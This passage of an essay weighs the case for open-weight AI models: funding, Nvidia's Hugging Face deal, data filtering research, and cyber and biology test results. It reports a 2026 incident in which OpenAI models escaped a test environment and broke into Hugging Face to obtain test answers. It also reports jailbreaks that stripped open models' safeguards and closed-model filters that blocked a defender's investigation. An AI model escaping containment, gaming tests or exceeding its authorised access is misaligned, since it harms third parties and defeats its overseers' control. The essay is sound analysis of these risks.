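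The advocates reasonably reply that open models can limit power without making it equal. A customer who can switch to an open model has a stronger bargaining position than one with only closed options. Ramaswamy and Perault add that free models lower the cost of starting a company, and the Open Source Initiative lists lower costs and a desire for greater control among the reasons people adopt them. There is evidence that people build on open models. Hugging Face counts more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen, and reports that South Korea and Switzerland are backing their own models to rely less on foreign suppliers.

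This reply seems right about customers, since open weights protect them from being cut off and probably keep prices lower. It is weaker on who controls the most capable systems, because the companies with the most computing power can use every open model as well as their own.

### What Andreessen Horowitz owns and funds

Andreessen Horowitz has invested in developers of both open and closed models. Besides Mistral, it has backed Black Forest Labs, which publishes weights for some of its image generators, and it led the first funding round of Thinking Machines. It has also invested in OpenAI, in Elon Musk's xAI and in Safe Superintelligence, a lab that has released no weights. If customers had saved $25 billion by leaving closed models, companies the firm partly owns would have borne some of the loss.

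These holdings make it hard to explain the firm's support for open weights as simple self-interest. Self-interest explains its opposition to regulation much better, since rules on developers could cost nearly every company on the list money.

Its political spending follows the same pattern. In August 2025 a16z helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections. The group started with commitments of more than $100 million, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, was another of its main backers. It opposes separate AI laws in each state, and its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. Ramaswamy and Perault also criticise an early version of that act. a16z, which champions open weights, and Brockman, whose company sells access to closed models, could both back the group because it sought lighter regulation,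 a goal that does not depend on whether developers publish their models.

Opponents spend money too. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. This spending doesn't show that either side is wrong, but it is a reason to check both sides' figures. Andreessen Horowitz's spending is better evidence of its view of regulation than of its commitment to openness.

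### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026, Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. About $11.9 billion is cash for shareholders, and up to $1 billion is stock to retain employees, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Nvidia : Hugging Face défend l'IA open source* (2026). *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the price at about 86 times Hugging Face's revenue, which implies revenue of around $150 million. Nvidia is presumably paying more for the platform's position than for its income.

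Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, writes that Delangue approached him. Huang promised that Hugging Face would remain open to every model builder, that developers could keep using any clouds and chips they chose, and that they would not need Nvidia's hardware. Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), which tracks corporate promises, notes that Nvidia put most of these commitments in its official filing on the deal, but the promise not to require Nvidia hardware came only from Huang.

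Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's CEO in November, effective immediately, after a two-week scandal (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately*). Colette Kress, the finance chief, took over temporarily. Delangue called it a very sad day and said Hugging Face would fight harder than ever for open source AI. On 17 November, Kress told investors that Nvidia remained committed to open models and would expand Hugging Face's platform (IT168, 2026, *英伟达最新表态：黄仁勋辞职后，开源AI的策略不变*). Nvidia expects to complete the deal in the first half of 2027.

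Nvidia has a clear commercial reason to support open models. Its largest customers are a few companies that could design their own chips. Lambert explains that Nvidia wants to avoid depending on them, and open models help by creating many smaller customers who need hardware. As models become cheaper and more plentiful, more of the profit in AI goes to chip sellers. Slashdot's *Jensen Huang's Fall Hits 'Open' Models In Boost to Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reproduces a *Financial Times* passage in which a senior figure at an AI company made the same point more critically, saying Huang wanted models to become commodities so that Nvidia would keep "the prime position in the value chain".

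On this account, open release spreads control over models, and Nvidia gains because open release leaves control over chips unchanged. Buying Hugging Face would also give Nvidia the main place where people find and download those models. The US Justice Department has been asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. Its officials are also examining whether Nvidia offered customers more chips in return for buying its other products, according to 鲍, in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*. The inquiry does not itself establish wrongdoing.

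Control over distribution is probably less of a worry than control over chips. An owner of Hugging Face could favour models that run best on its own chips, give rivals' hardware poorer support or change the terms for uploading. But it could not recall weights that people already have, and developers can post the same files elsewhere. Chips are much harder to replace than a hosting site. Hugging Face reports that most models on its site are optimised for Nvidia's processors, although support for AMD's is growing.

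Huang's departure could also shift control back towards the closed labs. Lambert thinks Nvidia will very likely stop funding open developers on the scale it had been. Another lab executive told the *Financial Times* that computing power would now become more concentrated among frontier labs and the largest cloud companies. If so, the American part of the open ecosystem depended heavily on Nvidia and, to a surprising degree, on Huang himself. Delangue, who calls concentration the biggest risk of AI, has agreed to sell Hugging Face, the ecosystem's main meeting place, to Nvidia. He may well be right that Nvidia will keep it open. Inside the Suits sensibly proposes checking, a year after the deal closes, whether developers can still upload, download and run a model built for AMD or Intel chips on equal terms.

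## Safety research and security incidents: is openness the smaller danger?

If open weights only partly limit the leading labs' power, the case for publishing them depends more on how much harm publication does. The advocates' oldest safety argument comes from software. In the late 1990s the programmer Eric Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He meant that if many people can read a program, someone will soon spot what is wrong with it. Even in software, this works only when people examine the code. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the open encryption program OpenSSL, was in the code for about two years before researchers reported it in 2014.

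### Reading code and reading weights

Source code consists of instructions that people wrote, so a reviewer can follow them, find the line that causes a fault, change it and check that the program works. Weights are billions of unlabelled numbers produced by training. No part of the file corresponds neatly to the model's information about viruses or its tendency to refuse some requests. Each behaviour depends on many weights, which also affect many other behaviours.

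People who examine a model mostly run it and see what it does, which a customer of a closed service can do too. Someone with the weights can also record the activity inside the network, switch parts of it off, or train it further and see what changes. This is a real advantage, but the work is slow and experimental. When a researcher finds a flaw, there is usually no line of code to correct, so the developer has to retrain the model, which can disturb other behaviour.

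Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, were not reporting a solution to this "black box" problem when Marc Andreessen told the Senate in October 2023 that recent advances had solved it. That same month, a team at Anthropic announced that it had broken down the activity of a tiny, single-layer model into several thousand recognisable features. GPT-3 has 96 layers, and the team described scaling the method up as an open challenge. In May, OpenAI had used GPT-4 to write explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, a model from 2019, but only about 1,000 of the explanations scored well.

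The tools have improved since then, but Andreessen's claim was false when he made it and would still be false today. By March 2025 Anthropic could trace some of the steps by which one of its commercial models reached an answer, but the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts Anthropic tried. The problem was still unsolved in 2026. After its own models broke into Hugging Face's systems that July, OpenAI (2026) asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour, even though it had all their weights. Governments also learn about models mainly by running them. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded the weights of a leading Chinese open model and gave the model tasks to perform.

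### Research that needed an open model

The research argument is much stronger. Pythia, which Stella Biderman and colleagues at EleutherAI published in 2023, is probably the best case for it. It is a family of language models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained each size twice, once on a public text collection called the Pile and once on a version without duplicates, and saved 154 checkpoints of each model. Models that share a version of the text were trained on it in the same order, so researchers can compare a small model with a large one at the same point in training.

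Language models can repeat passages of their training text word for word, which is a problem if the text contains personal details. One of the team's first studies tested whether developers could reduce this risk by placing sensitive text early in training, so that the model would forget it by the end. The team gave models the first 32 tokens of a training passage and counted the passage as memorised if the model reproduced the next 32 exactly. Memorised passages were spread through the training order about as evenly as chance would produce, so moving sensitive text to the beginning or the end would do little good.

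To make that finding, a researcher needs the training text, the order in which it was used, and the model itself. OpenAI's customers can use the model but have access to none of these. OpenAI's staff could have run the study, but outsiders could not have checked it.

Pythia is better evidence for open source AI in the Open Source Initiative's sense than for open weights, because someone with only the weights of Llama could not repeat the study. It also provides little evidence about releasing the most capable models, because its largest model was less than a tenth the size of GPT-3, which was already three years old. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, agrees in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that some safety research, including part of its own, requires weights. For a dangerous model, a developer could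 give the weights to selected researchers under tight security. This would serve fewer people, and they would depend on the developer to choose them, which Biderman objects to.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

EleutherAI has also worked on making open models safer. Developers usually add safeguards after a model has been trained on all its data. The knowledge these safeguards are meant to block stays in the model, and researchers have repeatedly recovered it with a few hundred steps of further training or fewer (a step is one update of the weights). *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model would be harder to tamper with if it had never learned the material. The team came from EleutherAI, UK AISI and the University of Oxford, and the original idea was Biderman's.

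They built a two-stage filter. The first stage searched every training document for terms associated with biological threats. Documents with at least two such terms went to a small classifier trained to tell worrying documents from ordinary biology. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and dropped everything the first stage caught, which removed 8.4% of documents from the main phase of training and 9.4% from a shorter final phase. They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and the same architecture as Pythia, on 550 billion tokens. They trained one of the models on unfiltered text for comparison.

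The team measured dangerous knowledge indirectly, with questions about harmless topics that tend to go with it. When the models were not shown a list of possible answers, the filtered ones did about as well as chance. Their scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading did not noticeably fall. When the researchers tried to restore the knowledge, the filtered models substantially resisted as many as 10,000 steps of further training on some 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Further training on ordinary encyclopaedia text quickly undid one of those safeguards but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

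O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps "is not a very large amount", since someone who can run a hundred steps can usually run thousands. They think good training text would be harder to get, and note that the test questions and related data cost their makers over $200,000. A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone supplies in the prompt, and no defence the team tried withstood every combination of attacks. Filtering works better for removing precise knowledge than for preventing general tendencies such as producing abusive text.

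The models were also small, handled only text and were weaker than other open models of their size. The experiment doesn't show whether filtering would still work in a far more capable model, which might work out some of the missing material from the science it did learn. Still, this is the best evidence that developers can lower the risk of an open release in advance. The team published its models but not the text it had filtered out.

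### Marginal risk and the 2024 review

A safeguard like this does not have to be perfect if the model adds little to what criminals can already do. For example, if a fraudster can get convincing scam emails from a closed service, a downloadable model that writes them equally well adds little risk.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, used this idea in its July 2024 review, which President Biden's order had requested. The NTIA advised monitoring open models without restricting them, but its advice was more conditional than advocates sometimes suggest. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to conclude that they would never be appropriate. It wanted the government to collect evidence, evaluate it against warning signs and act if the risks grew.

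The NTIA review judged models far weaker than today's. Meta had published the largest Llama 3.1 model only a week before the review appeared. By June 2026, GLM-5.2 roughly matched GPT-5.2, a leading closed model from December 2025, on CAISI's tests. The NTIA's method is still useful, but its verdict on the models of 2024 is not evidence about today's.

The method also has a problem: each open model becomes part of the baseline once it is published, so the next developer can compare its own model with a more dangerous one. If ten successive releases each raised the chance of a serious attack by 5%, every developer could call its own contribution small, but the chance would have risen by about 63% in total.

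OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, from August 2025, is a good example of a marginal-risk test. Before publishing its open model gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a copy to be as capable as possible at dangerous tasks in biology and computer security. The copy did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the company's threshold for high risk. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models. OpenAI took these results as support for releasing gpt-oss. That decision seems reasonable for one model, but a long series of such decisions could add up to a large change in risk.

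### What testers found in 2026

The best recent evidence is on computer security, where UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed like closed models from four months earlier on short hacking tasks and like one from just under seven months earlier on long simulated attacks. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports on tests run in July, before Moonshot published the model's weights. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On a separate test with 41 real software flaws, it never gained full control of the target, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so for about 20.

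Kimi K3 was therefore well behind the frontier. But UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it a way in, and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real one would usually be harder to attack. The results are several months old, and Moonshot has since released K3.1 Pro.

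The public evidence on biology is thinner. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested. It did not check whether the answers were accurate, so the finding does not show how useful they would be. Researchers at Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI defeated the built-in safeguards of all 21 open-weight models they tested, according to University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026). The help a determined user can get from an open model therefore depends mostly on what the model knows and can do, and less on how readily it answers.

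The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from October 2026, observes that developers and government institutes now treat a major AI-enabled biological, chemical or cyber attack as a credible concern. This observation is not an estimate of how likely such an attack is. None of these assessments measures how much an open model would raise the chance of a biological attack, which is the number advocates and their critics most need.

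### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 an AI system broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, says that a malicious dataset exploited two flaws in how the company processes uploads. The intruder collected credentials, moved through several internal clusters over a weekend, and got into a limited set of internal datasets. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with public models, but had not yet established whether the intruder had reached customers' data.

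To reconstruct the attack, the company had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. It first sent the material to leading closed models through their commercial services, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours work that would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials in it, inside the company.

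Hugging Face did not know which model had attacked it. Five days later OpenAI revealed that its closed models were responsible, among them GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability and had deliberately reduced some of their refusals. The models got out of the test environment through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them.

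The incident supports the fairly modest claim that defenders should have a capable model they can run themselves before they need it. Hugging Face draws this lesson, and SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly warns defenders not to assume that their tools will work on real attack material.

The incident is weaker evidence that such a model must be free for everyone to download. The closed models could have done the analysis if their providers had recognised Hugging Face as a defender, and OpenAI has since admitted the company to a programme for trusted security users. The weakness of such a programme is that the provider decides who gets in and how quickly, and in this case the provider, OpenAI, had also unintentionally caused the attack. But few victims have Hugging Face's engineers and hardware, so many would struggle to run GLM-5.2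 in an emergency even though it is free. Hugging Face says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

Attackers can download GLM-5.2 too. A few weeks before the breach, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that hackers were discussing on forums how to get around the model's limits. No provider can ban hackers who run a local copy.

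Clem Delangue said the incident proved that AI safety will be solved "in the open", with broad access for every defender. One incident cannot prove that, and part of this one favours closed models. OpenAI afterwards deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it, which it could not have done if the public already had the weights.

### Who gains first, and who can undo the damage

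The strongest objection to open release is that attackers can act before defenders are ready, and the release can't be reversed. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) acknowledges the advocates' argument that more people can audit an open model and find weaknesses together, but counters that open weights favour attackers and can't be recalled. An attacker needs only one usable flaw and can start looking on the day of release, while defenders have to find the flaw, write a fix and persuade everyone affected to install it. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) also predicts that defenders will need time to find and build the right AI tools.

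UK AISI regards the lag between closed and open models as a head start for defenders, who can use closed models to prepare before the same abilities become available without safeguards. By its figures, that head start is now roughly four to seven months. Defenders would have none if the most capable model were open from the first day. Open models help defenders too, as Hugging Face found, but so far mostly after closed models had revealed which abilities to expect.

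The advocates answer that closed models offer less protection than this assumes. The July letter, which lists the security company CrowdStrike as a signer in the version Nvidia published, makes the well-supported point that closed models can fail or be breached. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes malicious uses of Claude that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyber operations and biology, but it doesn't cover misuse the company failed to catch.

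In April, Fortune (2026) wrote that a group of outsiders had reportedly been using Claude Mythos Preview since its release, though Anthropic had limited it to about 40 companies. The group was not using it for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier. A model's abilities can also spread when a company sells access to it. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reports OpenAI's allegation that Moonshot trained on outputs from OpenAI's models on a large scale. If that is true, keeping weights private delays but does not prevent the spread of dangerous abilities.

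The Hugging Face case also gives some support to the charge that closed models are single points of failure. Filters on the closed services stopped the investigation, and an open model allowed it to continue.

These failures reduce the marginal risk of publishing weights, because they show that dangerous people can already get some of what they would download, but they do not eliminate it. Anthropic could stop the misuse it found. The group that got into Mythos had access to the model but not its weights, as far as has been reported, so Anthropic could in principle shut it out. A thief who copied the weights would have them for good, and the developer would be as helpless as if it had published them. Even so, theft by one person or government would give fewer people access than publication would.

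How much this difference matters depends on the harm. In computer security, a mistaken release is damaging but often survivable. It is much less survivable in biology, where Amodei expects defences to take years. If a model could seriously help someone make a new pathogen, being unable to recall its weights is a much stronger reason not to publish them, and the faults of closed labs are mainly a reason to guard the weights better.
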